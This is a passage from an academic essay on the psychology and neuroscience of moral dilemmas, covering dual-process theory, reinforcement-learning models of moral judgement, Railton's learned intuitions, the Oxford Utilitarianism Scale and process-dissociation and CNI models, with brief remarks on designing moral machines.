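Studies of brain damage can provide evidence about causes. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In Quinlan and Cohen's summary, the patients approved of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge more often than matched controls. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that such patients usually judge other moral dilemmas normally. In personal dilemmas they also answer faster than other people, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal, changes less.

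Greene's account predicts this result if the damage weakens the emotional response and leaves the reasoning intact. Critics replied that the damage extended into a frontal area that Greene had linked to controlled reasoning, so by his account the patients should have approved less often. Greene answered that the damage to the medial areas explained the result. He argued that without a strong feeling to override, the patients had no conflict to settle and did not need the part of the brain that settles it. Quinlan and Cohen object that he was adjusting the account to fit the result. The objection has some merit, but the patients' speed in answering and weak skin responses support his explanation.

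A second finding is harder to explain by a loss of emotion. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with the same kind of damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, although someone who felt less resentment should be more willing to take the money. Perhaps patients who cannot weigh competing considerations rely on a simple explicit rule, such as "save the most lives" or "refuse unfair offers". That would explain both results, but it would also mean that their approval of pushing the man need not come from careful reasoning.

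Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage approved of sacrifices less often than controls and showed more emotional arousal. This was surprising because Amit and Greene had found that people approve of sacrifices more often when something disrupts their visual imagery. Greene proposes that patients who cannot fully imagine the situation rely more on their feelings about the type of action. Craver and colleagues (2016) did not find the effect in people with amnesia, so it may not be robust.

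### Reasoning under load

If approving of a sacrifice depends on controlled reasoning, it should be harder for people whose working memory is busy. Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008. Participants read dilemmas while a stream of digits ran across the screen, and in one condition they also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Quinlan and Cohen report that this extra task slowed consequentialist judgements but not deontological ones. It did not significantly change how often people made either judgement. Approving of the harm apparently required some working memory, but most people who would have approved without the extra task still did so with it.

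Later results are mixed. Trémolière and Bonnefon had people memorise a pattern of dots while they judged whether to kill one person to save either five or 500. A complicated pattern reduced approval when the sacrifice would save five, but made no difference when it would save 500. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reviews other experiments that also found fewer consequentialist judgements under load.

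The largest test, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), found no such effect. It compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait, and 143 people under cognitive load with 168 who were not. People under time pressure made consequentialist judgements 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for those who waited. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what Greene's account predicts. Cognitive load made no significant difference either. If controlled reasoning does contribute to consequentialist judgements, interfering with it seems to change few people's answers.

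### The problem with the response times

McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the response times from the 2001 study, looking at individual dilemmas instead of averages for each type. They found that the result came from a few personal dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the proposed action. Almost everyone quickly rejects an obviously outrageous suggestion, so these dilemmas added many fast rejections and hardly any approvals, making the average rejection faster than the average approval. When the researchers removed these dilemmas, people were still slower to judge personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, but the crucial difference in speed between approving and rejecting disappeared.

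Greene (2009) replied in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* that McGuire and colleagues had confused the dual-process account with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas. He thought the account could survive without that distinction, and he cited later patient studies, imaging and behavioural experiments in its support. This is a fair defence of the general idea that two processes compete, but the 2001 response times no longer provide evidence for it.

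Baron and Gürçay (2017) identified a more general problem. People tend to be slow to give an answer that is unusual for them. If few people approve of pushing the man, those who do will be slow for this reason alone. To remove this effect, Baron and Gürçay estimated how inclined each person was to make consequentialist judgements and how strongly each dilemma discouraged such judgements. They then compared the response times for approving and rejecting when a person was equally likely to do either. If approval required people to correct an initial rejection, it should still have taken longer, but it did not in their meta-analysis of 26 data sets.

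Bago and De Neys (2019) tested the order of events more directly. They asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, then to think about the dilemma and answer again. Quinlan and Cohen report that people gave a consequentialist answer both times in about 74% of cases, changed from a deontological to a consequentialist answer in 11%, and gave a deontological answer both times in 10%. So nearly nine in ten of the final consequentialist answers matched the person's first answer.

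Since about 85% of the final answers were consequentialist, most of these dilemmas probably provoked a weaker aversion than Footbridge does. Greene could therefore say that participants often had little aversion to override. Even so, the experiments refute the idea that people generally reach consequentialist judgements by correcting a deontological first reaction.

### Weighing instead of overriding

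Quinlan and Cohen also question whether the original account predicts slow approvals. If the two processes race and the first to finish decides the answer, the slower one cannot interfere. If the brain waits for both, conflict should delay rejections as much as approvals. Greene had not described the competition precisely enough to explain why it should delay only approvals.

In the revised account, the emotional response and the value of the outcome are two inputs to an overall judgement. Shenhav and Greene (2014) scanned 35 people as they judged dilemmas by how they felt about the action, by its results alone, or all things considered. Activity in the amygdala increased with people's negative feelings about the action and was lower when they approved of it. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was most active when they judged all things considered. May, Workman and colleagues, in *The Neuroscience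 of Moral Judgment*, conclude that this region is probably where people weigh their gut feelings against other considerations, and is unlikely to be the source of those feelings. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, suggest that it regulates emotion.

Hutcherson and colleagues (2015) had participants rate actions separately for how they felt about them and how good the results would be, then judge dilemmas that combined those actions. The emotional ratings correlated with activity in regions including the anterior cingulate, and the ratings of results with activity in a different set, including the temporoparietal junction. Overall judgements correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The team concluded that people form the two appraisals in parallel and then combine them. The results support the idea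 that moral judgement has two inputs, but not the roles originally assigned to brain regions, in which the anterior cingulate detects conflict and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex calculates benefits.

A simple model shows how weighing could also explain the response times. Let *N* be the number of lives an action would save overall, *w* the weight a person gives to each life, and *E* the strength of her aversion to the action. Her overall judgement is

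*V* = *wN* − *E*.

She approves if *V* is positive and rejects if it is negative, and she takes longest when *V* is close to zero. In Footbridge, *N* is 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose that *w* is 1 for everyone, most people have an aversion of 8, and a few have an aversion of 3. The majority get *V* = −4 and reject the push quickly. The few get *V* = 1 and approve slowly because *V* is close to zero, and neither group has overridden a first reaction. If the push would save 500 people, *N* is 499 and even the majority approve easily, which would fit Trémolière and Bonnefon's finding that load made no difference in such cases.

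The model does not explain where the aversion comes from. One proposal is that the brain has learned from experience that actions like pushing people tend to turn out badly, and so assigns them a low value.

### Which regions respond to dilemmas as such

All these studies concern how people judge dilemmas, so their results could reflect moral judgement in general rather than dilemmas in particular. Fu and colleagues compared 22 articles on dilemmas (713 participants) with 28 articles on moral judgements that involve no dilemma (755 participants). In a typical task without a dilemma, people judge whether a statement such as "The elderly are useless" is right or wrong. The researchers mapped the brain activity each study reported, allowed for some uncertainty about each location, and looked for places where the studies agreed more than chance would predict.

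Both kinds of task engaged mostly the same regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction on both sides, and the precuneus, which is next to the posterior cingulate. Dilemmas engaged two regions somewhat more. One is the temporoparietal junction, which people use to think about what others believe and intend. The other is the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the medial region, which researchers have linked to conflict between possible responses.

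This difference doesn't establish that any brain region responds specifically to dilemmas, although one may. Fu and colleagues tested it without fully correcting for the number of places in the brain they compared, which makes chance findings more likely. The dilemmas were all about unpleasant events, whereas many of the other tasks were about good deeds. When they compared only tasks with unpleasant content, no region was more active in dilemmas. Almost all the dilemma studies also asked what the participant would do, while most of the others asked about someone else's conduct.

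Dilemmas did not consistently engage the amygdala or the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. These two regions appeared only in a further analysis, which used a large database to find regions that tend to be active at the same time as those that dilemmas did consistently engage. This does not refute Greene's account, because the researchers had too few studies to separate personal from impersonal dilemmas and did not compare people who approved of a sacrifice with people who rejected it. But activity in these two regions, which are among the most important to the account, is evidently not a reliable sign that someone is facing a dilemma.

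### A fast check and a slower calculation

A designer could base a machine on Greene's account. One part would quickly check whether a possible action belongs to a suspect type, such as using force against a person. Another would take longer to predict the results of each option and compare them.

The human evidence partly supports this design. People seem to react to the type of action as well as its results, and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changes how much the type of action matters to them. There is much less evidence that the check comes first and that reasoning then corrects it. A machine that resembled people in this respect would make both assessments at once and combine them.

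It would also treat the check as one consideration among others. Most participants in the 2001 study approved of smothering the baby, although this is as violent and personal as pushing a man off a bridge. A designer might still want the check to be an absolute veto, perhaps because she does not trust the machine's predictions. That could be a good reason, but it would not be based on how people make such judgements.

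The difference in speed does not carry over directly to machines either. People may find it hard to keep the numbers in mind while they resist a strong feeling, but a computer can compare five with one instantly. The harder step is predicting what an action would cause, as with the programs for double effect. A check based only on the type of action avoids that prediction, so it could be useful in an emergency even if the dual-process account is wrong about people.

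The designer would still have to decide which actions should trigger the check. Greene and colleagues wrote in 2001 that their conclusion was descriptive and did not show any judgement to be right or wrong. If the designer copied the human trigger, the machine would be more reluctant to push someone than to drop him through a trapdoor. People at least use their own muscles in one case and a mechanism in the other, but a robot uses a motor for both.

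## Two ways of learning what an action is worth

Cushman (2013) and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, proposed that people learn from experience much of their aversion to acts like pushing the man, through a process that computer scientists had already described as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and punishments, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. It can do this in two ways.

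In model-based valuation, a learner judges an action by working out its likely results. The learner builds a model of its surroundings that records what each action leads to and how good each result is, then searches the model for the best course of action. It can change its plans as soon as it learns something new, but the search becomes very long when there are many possible actions and results.

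Model-free valuation means looking up how much reward an action has brought in the past. The learner keeps one number for each action in each kind of situation and picks the action with the highest number. This takes very little computation, but the number doesn't include any information about why the action is good or bad.

Experiments on rats show the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, which a stored value for pressing would explain. Under other conditions it doesn't press, as if it knows that the lever only brings food, so rats probably use both methods.

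Cushman thinks this distinction describes moral judgement better than the contrast between emotion and reasoning. Someone who would push the man must care about the five people as well as count them, and someone who objects must first work out what pushing him involves. Both processes therefore handle information and assign value, but one assigns it to outcomes and the other to actions.

### A worked example

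A model-free learner updates its stored value each time it acts:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the learner got and the one it expected. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the stored value. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to signal these errors. When researchers gave monkeys juice, these neurons at first fired as the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead.

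Suppose an agent has pushed people three times and received a reward of −10 each time. Its learning rate is 0.5, and its stored value for pushing started at 0. These numbers are only illustrative.

- After the first push, the value is 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5.
- After the second, it is −5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −7.5.
- After the third, it is −7.5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 7.5) = −8.75.

Nobody has punished or rewarded the agent for flipping a switch, so its stored value for that action is still 0. The agent also plans, counting each death as −1, so in both Switch and Footbridge, acting gives −1 and doing nothing gives −5. It then averages the stored and planned values.

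| Option | Stored value | Planned value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Push the man | −8.75 | −1 | −4.875 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |

Flipping the switch has a higher value than doing nothing, and doing nothing has a higher value than pushing. The agent therefore gives the majority's answer in both cases, without any rule about rights or intentions. Crockett adds the values, though averaging them would lead to the same choices here. Crockett then converts the totals into probabilities, so the agent usually chooses the option with the higher total.

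Doing nothing has a stored value of 0 in the table because, according to Cushman, the brain mainly stores values for actions and not for the option of refraining, which is always available. He uses this to explain why people think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote.

The agent would also drop the man through the trapdoor, since that only requires using a switch. Most people in Greene's experiment approved of this too, a result that moral grammar could not explain.

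But the result depends on the numbers. A reward of −10 makes one playground shove as bad as ten deaths. If each punishment were −1 instead, the stored value would be −0.875 and the agent would push the man. Even with the original numbers, it would push if ten people were on the track, because doing nothing would then average −5. A stored value can be outweighed, so it is not an absolute prohibition. Cushman (2015) later asked why morality so often feels like an absolute constraint if people make moral decisions the same way they make other decisions.

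### Means and side effects

The agent does not distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. People seem to, since they judge Hauser and colleagues' two versions of Loop differently. The bystander throws a switch in both versions, so the value stored for throwing a switch cannot explain the difference.

Cushman proposes that people also store values for the steps of a plan. Someone making coffee learns that getting milk is a useful goal to adopt. Similarly, people learn that adopting the goal of harming someone usually turns out badly. Stopping the trolley with a man's body requires that goal, whereas Switch only requires the goal of diverting a trolley.

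Crockett adds a third system, which she calls Pavlovian. It produces reflexes, such as withdrawing from something unpleasant, and she suggests that it also makes people flinch from unpleasant thoughts. On her account, someone who thinks of a death while planning an action gives less weight to that death and to anything that depends on it. Suppose each life saved counts as 1, each death counts as −1, and flinching halves the weight. Without flinching, acting is worth 5 − 1 = 4. In Switch, the five survive whether or not the workman dies, so only his death loses weight, and acting is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In Trapdoor, saving the five depends on the man's death, so his death and the lives saved all lose weight, and acting is worth 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. This would mean that people object to using someone as a means partly because they do not fully think through what it would achieve.

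### Violence that harms nobody

If people store values for actions themselves, they should recoil from a typically harmful action even when they know it will do no harm. *Simulating Murder*, by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, tested this with 108 people. One group hit a false leg with a hammer and a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in a research assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third made similar but innocent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenter told participants that each attack was pretend and would hurt nobody.

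The team measured how strongly participants' blood vessels resisted blood flow, because this resistance increases under negative stress. While people thought about what was coming, it rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform an attack, 34 in those about to watch one and 29 in the innocent group. If only the thought of an injured victim had upset participants, watching should have affected them as much as performing. The difference suggests that they were also averse to performing the attack itself.

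These findings warrant caution. The team excluded 33 people from these measurements, mostly because of equipment faults or implausible readings. Performers and watchers reported similar negative feelings afterwards, and performing the attacks did not make people less willing to approve of sacrifices in later dilemmas. People whose blood vessels reacted more strongly did approve less often, with a correlation of −0.32. But in a separate experiment, the team found almost the same correlation (−0.31) when the stress came from mental arithmetic. The correlation may therefore reflect how strongly people react to stress in general.

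The experiment also cannot show where the aversion came from. Most participants had presumably never shot anyone. Cushman suggests that people can acquire stored values by watching others, seeing films or being told what happens, although he notes that the brain's learning signals seem weaker when people watch than when they act.

Miller and Cushman (2013) propose in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* that people's own aversion to an action also influences how they judge others who do it. Cushman describes a study in which people rated how upset they would be by various experiences. Those who said they would be more upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrifices in dilemmas, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Their ratings for seeing a footballer break his leg predicted these judgements weakly or not at all.

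### Is a bad record enough to make an action wrong?

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argues that this kind of learning is not enough to explain deontological judgments. She imagines Sam, who goes to a café every morning until an armed robber comes in. Sam's stored value for visiting cafés falls sharply and he may never go to one again, but he doesn't conclude that other customers are doing wrong. The people who fired the replica gun presumably didn't think they were doing wrong either. Ayars suggests that people condemn an action when they also recognise that it breaks a moral rule. The stage-knife study does not rule this out, because people who care strongly about a rule against harm might both condemn sacrifices and dislike pretending to stab someone.

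This seems right, and Cushman's account can partly accommodate it. He accepts that people follow explicit rules, and suggests that they may store a value for the mental act of applying one. But then stored values alone don't explain the judgement, because we also need to explain where the rule came from.

Ayars's second objection is that if people learn the aversion from experience, those with different experiences should give different verdicts. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so they should have learned a stronger aversion to it. Yet in a study of 8,778 people, men approved of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge slightly more than women did. Children as young as three condemn the push. People also object to pushing the man with a long pole about as much as pushing him by hand, although hardly anyone has been punished for pushing someone with a pole.

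She also argued that verdicts barely differ between cultures, but the later survey of 42 countries found considerable differences. Another objection is that children condemn the push at an early age, to which Ayars mentions the possible reply that very little experience may be enough. In the worked example, the agent already refuses to push after a single punishment, when the stored value is −5 and pushing averages −3. This reply answers the objection but makes the account harder to test, because almost everyone would have had the necessary experience. A better test would compare people whose experiences of pushing differ but who are otherwise alike.

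Ayars's third objection is that people should learn similar values for harming someone as a means and for knowingly harming them as a side effect. Both lead to distress and usually to punishment, so it is unclear why people would learn a lower value for the first. Cushman could reply that people store values only for their goals, but Ayars found little evidence for that. Crockett's explanation avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how often people were punished for each kind of harm. Ayars considered none of her objections decisive, and Cushman thinks that some aversions, such as the aversion to incest, are partly innate.

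### Agents with moral rewards

A programmer can give a machine both kinds of valuation, whether or not those kinds explain human judgement. *Moral Gridworlds* (Haas, 2020) describes simple simulated environments in which artificial agents would learn to value and respond to moral considerations. In one, an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, as people do in economic experiments.

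The ultimatum game shows what such training involves. Suppose an agent divides ten coins and keeps *m* of them, and that the other player accepts anything. The designer subtracts a penalty for taking more than half, so that when *m* is above 5 the reward is

*m* − *k*(*m* − 5).

If *k* is less than 1, an extra coin is always worth more than the penalty, and the agent learns to keep all ten. If *k* is greater than 1, it learns to keep five. The designer therefore decides how fair the agent will be by choosing *k*, and she cannot find out which value is right by training the agent.

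Suppose instead that there is no penalty but the other player rejects unfair offers. The agent again learns to make fairer offers, but because unfair ones lose it money. To find out which lesson the agent has learned, the designer could put it in a game where the other player cannot refuse. An agent trained only on profit should learn to take everything there.

This approach can succeed only if the reward measures what matters morally and what the agent learns carries over to situations unlike its training. Haas's gridworlds are a theoretical proposal, so they are a plan for studying how to meet these requirements more than evidence that anyone has met them. The reward can also fail to measure what matters morally when developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers, since people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

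A purely model-free machine that had learned a strong aversion to pushing people might refuse to push a child out of the path of a car. The designer could include the car in the machine's description of the situation, but the machine would then need experience of that situation too. A machine that plans would avoid this problem, provided it could predict what the push would do.

### Railton on learned intuitions

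The philosopher Peter Railton thinks people learn much more than which actions bring punishment. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues that children build models of other people by constantly predicting what they will do and correcting their mistakes, much as they learn a language. By nine months, infants can work out someone's goal from their behaviour. At three or four, children will resist an adult's rule that they consider harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. He thinks a moral intuition draws on this experience, even if the person cannot explain the intuition, and is often a sensible response to the situation.

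Railton questions whether an aversion to pushing explains the trolley verdicts, and he asked his students about two new cases. In Beckon, you wave to a large man on the far side of the track so that he walks towards you, into the path of the trolley, and his body stops it. In Wave, you signal to the five to step aside, which saves them, but another man also sees the signal, steps onto the track and is killed. Between 60% and 70% said you should not beckon, and between 70% and 90% said you should wave. Both actions are gestures made from a distance, so neither the use of force nor bad past experience with waving can explain the difference.

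Cushman could say that only Beckon involves the goal of harming someone, but about 80% of Railton's students would turn the trolley in Loop, where the man's body also stops it. When Railton asked whether they would trust a roommate who had done these things, most said their trust would not change after Switch, Loop or Wave, but would fall after Footbridge or Beckon. He suggests that people judge an action partly by imagining what kind of person would do it.

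The students may instead have lost trust in the roommate because they already thought the action wrong. These were also informal classroom polls, which Railton calls only suggestive. Still, they show that a theory about pushing alone is too narrow.

If Railton is right about character, people may apply different standards to machines. He also asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its one passenger, to avoid five people on a crossing. Over several years, approval rose from 35% to 65%, while verdicts on Footbridge hardly changed. Railton thinks students stopped seeing the car as a person with a character and began to consider which general rule would be best. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) takes the opposite approach, proposing a virtue-based framework for artificial moral cognition.

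Railton thinks machines might acquire moral sensitivity as children do. The machines would watch people interact, predict what happens next over longer and longer periods, and take part in shared tasks. They would start with curiosity and a willingness to trust and cooperate, which they could adjust with experience. His main evidence is that programs have learned much of the structure of language from examples, without being given the grammar.

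That success makes it plausible that a machine could learn to recognise what people regard as harm or betrayal. It does not show that the machine would care about avoiding them, since a con artist also needs to predict how people will feel. Railton recognises that a machine would have to give people's goals weight for their own sake, and he hopes that intelligent machines would see that humans are more useful as partners than as subordinates. But that usefulness gives a machine a reason to cooperate only as long as cooperation benefits it.

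People may also get worse feedback on their moral judgments than on other kinds of judgment. A child who misjudges where a ball will land sees the mistake when it lands, but someone who wrongly thinks a custom is fair may never find out, especially if everyone around them agrees. Railton notes that infants come to favour people who seem to belong to their own group. A machine that learned to predict people with this bias accurately could learn the same favouritism, and checking its predictions would not reveal the problem.

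## What people's answers to dilemmas measure

Psychologists label answers to dilemmas "utilitarian" or "deontological" after moral theories that most people have never studied. Someone who sacrifices one person to save five may therefore not be reasoning as a utilitarian, and the answer may reveal something else about how they think.

### Ordinary reasons instead of theories

In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues that we can learn little or nothing about utilitarianism from these answers. In his view, ordinary morality contains many separate duties, such as not killing, not lying and helping people in danger, and few are absolute. Most people think lying is generally wrong but would lie to prevent a murder. They also think it is better to save more lives than fewer, especially in an emergency. So someone who approves of pushing the man may think that, in this case, the duty to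 rescue five people outweighs the duty not to kill one.

Utilitarianism requires much more than that, because people must always produce the greatest total well-being, counting strangers and animals as well as friends. If those who approve of the push accepted this, they should also be willing to sacrifice one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one, but Kahane thinks hardly anyone would be.

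In the weighing model from the discussion of the dual-process account, a person approves if *wN* − *E* is positive, so someone could approve of one sacrifice and reject the other. Suppose a person gives each life a weight *w* of 1 and has an aversion *E* of 3. Killing one to save five saves four lives overall, which gives 4 − 3 = 1, so she approves. Killing one to save two saves one life overall, which gives 1 − 3 = −2, so she rejects it. A strict utilitarian has an *E* of 0 and approves of both.

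Kahane also points out that most participants approve of some sacrifices and reject others. We should expect this if they keep the rule against harming people but sometimes find that other reasons outweigh it. It would make no sense if they had given up the rule. People who approve of sacrifices are also not especially likely to reject other rules, such as the rule against lying. Their answers depend on whether the victims are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers, which a utilitarian would consider irrelevant in itself.

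When researchers ask whether pushing the man is "acceptable", they can't distinguish a utilitarian who thinks you must push him from someone who thinks you may push him or not, because both will say yes. Studies that separate the two views suggest that most people who approve think the sacrifice is permissible but not required.

Some of the dilemmas are also poor tests of the theories. In the crying baby case, smothering the baby saves your own life, so a selfish person could approve of it. The baby will die whatever you do, and many non-utilitarians count that as a reason in favour of smothering it. One dilemma in the 2001 study was whether to murder an annoying architect, which no utilitarian would recommend. Transplant is a much clearer test, but later studies often left it out because they used only dilemmas that divided participants, and almost everybody rejects Transplant.

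Better dilemmas would solve these last problems but not the general one. Kahane offers no data on sacrificing one person to save two, so that part of his case rests on a prediction, though a very plausible one. His argument also counts more against the vocabulary of the dual-process account than against the account itself, which does not require people to accept any theory. But he does raise a difficulty for the account. It takes little effort to see that five is more than one, so if approving of a sacrifice takes effort, people are probably using it to weigh one duty against another, which is not distinctively utilitarian.

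### Two dimensions of utilitarian thinking

If approving of the push were a sign of a utilitarian outlook, people who approve should also care unusually strongly about distant strangers. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) tested this by treating two parts of utilitarianism as separate dimensions. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, even when that requires great personal sacrifice.

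The team began with 94 statements, had 11 moral philosophers review them, and gave a revised list of 77 to 960 people online. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people tend to agree or disagree with together. The resulting Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has nine statements. Five concern impartial beneficence, including one that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. Four concern instrumental harm, including one that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

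Scores on the two parts were almost unrelated. The correlation was 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two parts also went with different traits and attitudes in the second sample:

| Measure | Correlation with impartial beneficence | Correlation with instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
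| Concern for people in distress | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identifying with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Approving of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge | 0.21 | 0.32 |

Many earlier studies had found that people with psychopathic traits, which include callousness and a lack of guilt, approve of sacrifices more often. This would make sense if approval can come from caring less about the person on the bridge, and not only from concern for the greater good.

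The last row fits the theory less well. People who scored high on impartial beneficence were also somewhat more likely to approve of sacrifices, and the difference between the two correlations in that row was not significant. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found no such link. Kahane and colleagues suggest the wording may matter, because the new dilemmas asked what someone called Adam should do and the old ones asked what "you" should do.

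The way the researchers built the scale also favoured a clean separation between its two parts. For example, they dropped one statement partly because it involved both harm and impartiality. But such choices cannot explain why the two parts relate so differently to empathy and charity, and those differences are the best evidence that the parts are distinct.

Among 81 people working or studying in moral philosophy, the correlation between the two parts was 0.75. Philosophers who accept the utilitarian principle see that it has both implications, so they tend to accept both or neither. The correlation is probably higher than it would be among philosophers in general, because the team recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it. Still, the contrast with other people shows why an answer can be good evidence of a philosopher's theory but poor evidence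 of anyone else's. Few people in the wider samples were close to being utilitarians, and only about one in twenty averaged 5 or more on the seven-point scale.

Conway and Kahane, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, agree that sacrificial dilemmas do not show which theory someone holds. Conway, a psychologist, still thinks they are useful for studying how people decide. He compares them to a choice between a house and a flat, where we can ask what attracted people to one and put them off the other even though they didn't choose on principle. Researchers have to separate these two influences, since someone may approve of sacrificing one person to save five either because she cares a lot about the five or because she cares little about the one.

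### Process dissociation

Process dissociation separates these influences by giving people two versions of each dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, causing harm produces the better outcome, as in Footbridge. In a congruent dilemma, the harm isn't worth it, so concern for outcomes and a rule against harm both favour refusing. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017) includes a dilemma in which you could torture someone to stop a bomb. The bomb would kill several people in the incongruent version but contains only paint in the congruent one.

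The method assumes that each answer arises in one of three ways. With probability *U*, the person chooses whatever gives the better outcome. If she doesn't, then with probability *D* she refuses to cause harm. If neither tendency decides the matter, she accepts the harm. Someone can therefore refuse in a congruent dilemma through either tendency, but in an incongruent one only through the second:

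P(reject harm | congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

The probabilities of accepting harm are 1 minus these. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *U*, and rearranging the second gives *D*:

*U* = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

*D* = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Then *U* = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and *D* = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. The table compares this person with two other imaginary people.

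| Person | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Carl | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

An ordinary trolley experiment uses only incongruent dilemmas, so Anna and Ben would look the same and Carl would look the most utilitarian of the three. But Ben has stronger tendencies of both kinds than Anna, and they cancel out when they conflict. Carl is the least responsive to outcomes, and he approves of the most sacrifices because he is more willing to cause harm.

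Real people show similar patterns. Conway reports that people with antisocial traits score lower on both measures, especially on refusing harm, while people who care strongly about being moral score higher on both. The apparent link between psychopathy and utilitarianism therefore seems to arise because a single answer combines two influences.

One study suggests that people who refuse to cause harm care about the victim and are not merely trying to avoid feeling guilty. Christov-Moore and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 adults as they watched videos of a needle piercing a hand, and gave them the dilemmas at least a month later. Participants with a stronger response in a frontal region involved in representing other people's pain had higher *D* scores, but the response was unrelated to *U* scores. The sample was small, so the result needs repeating.

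### Consequences, norms and inaction

Process dissociation also doesn't separate an objection to harm from a reluctance to act. In all its dilemmas, causing harm requires acting and refusing doesn't, so someone who dislikes intervening in anything will get a high *D* score even if she has no particular objection to harm.

The CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews, adds dilemmas that reverse this. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). Each dilemma comes in four versions. In one set, you run a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, you could give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you let her out of quarantine to go home for treatment, which could spread the virus. In each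 pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and only causes stomach cramps in the other.

The model works like process dissociation with an extra step. A person chooses based on the consequences with probability *C*. If they don't, they follow the norm with probability *N*. If they do neither, they do nothing with probability *I* and act with probability 1 − *I*. The last column of the table below shows how often someone would act if *C* is 0.2, *N* is 0.5 and *I* is 0.6.

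| Proposed action | Virus | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the lethal drug | Deadly | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.36 |
| Give the lethal drug | Cramps | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.16 |
| Send her home | Cramps | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.76 |
| Send her home | Deadly | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) | 0.56 |

Researchers look for the values of *C*, *N* and *I* that best fit the observed frequencies. In this example, they can find *C* and *N* by subtracting. The first two rows differ by *C*, which is 0.20. The second and fourth differ by (1 − *C*)*N*, which is 0.40, so *N* is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5.

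The first two rows are also the incongruent and congruent dilemmas of process dissociation. Someone who saw only those would reject harm in 64% of the incongruent dilemmas and 84% of the congruent ones, which gives *U* = 0.20 and *D* = 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. That high *D* combines a moderate respect for the norm with a moderate reluctance to act, and separating the two requires the last two rows.

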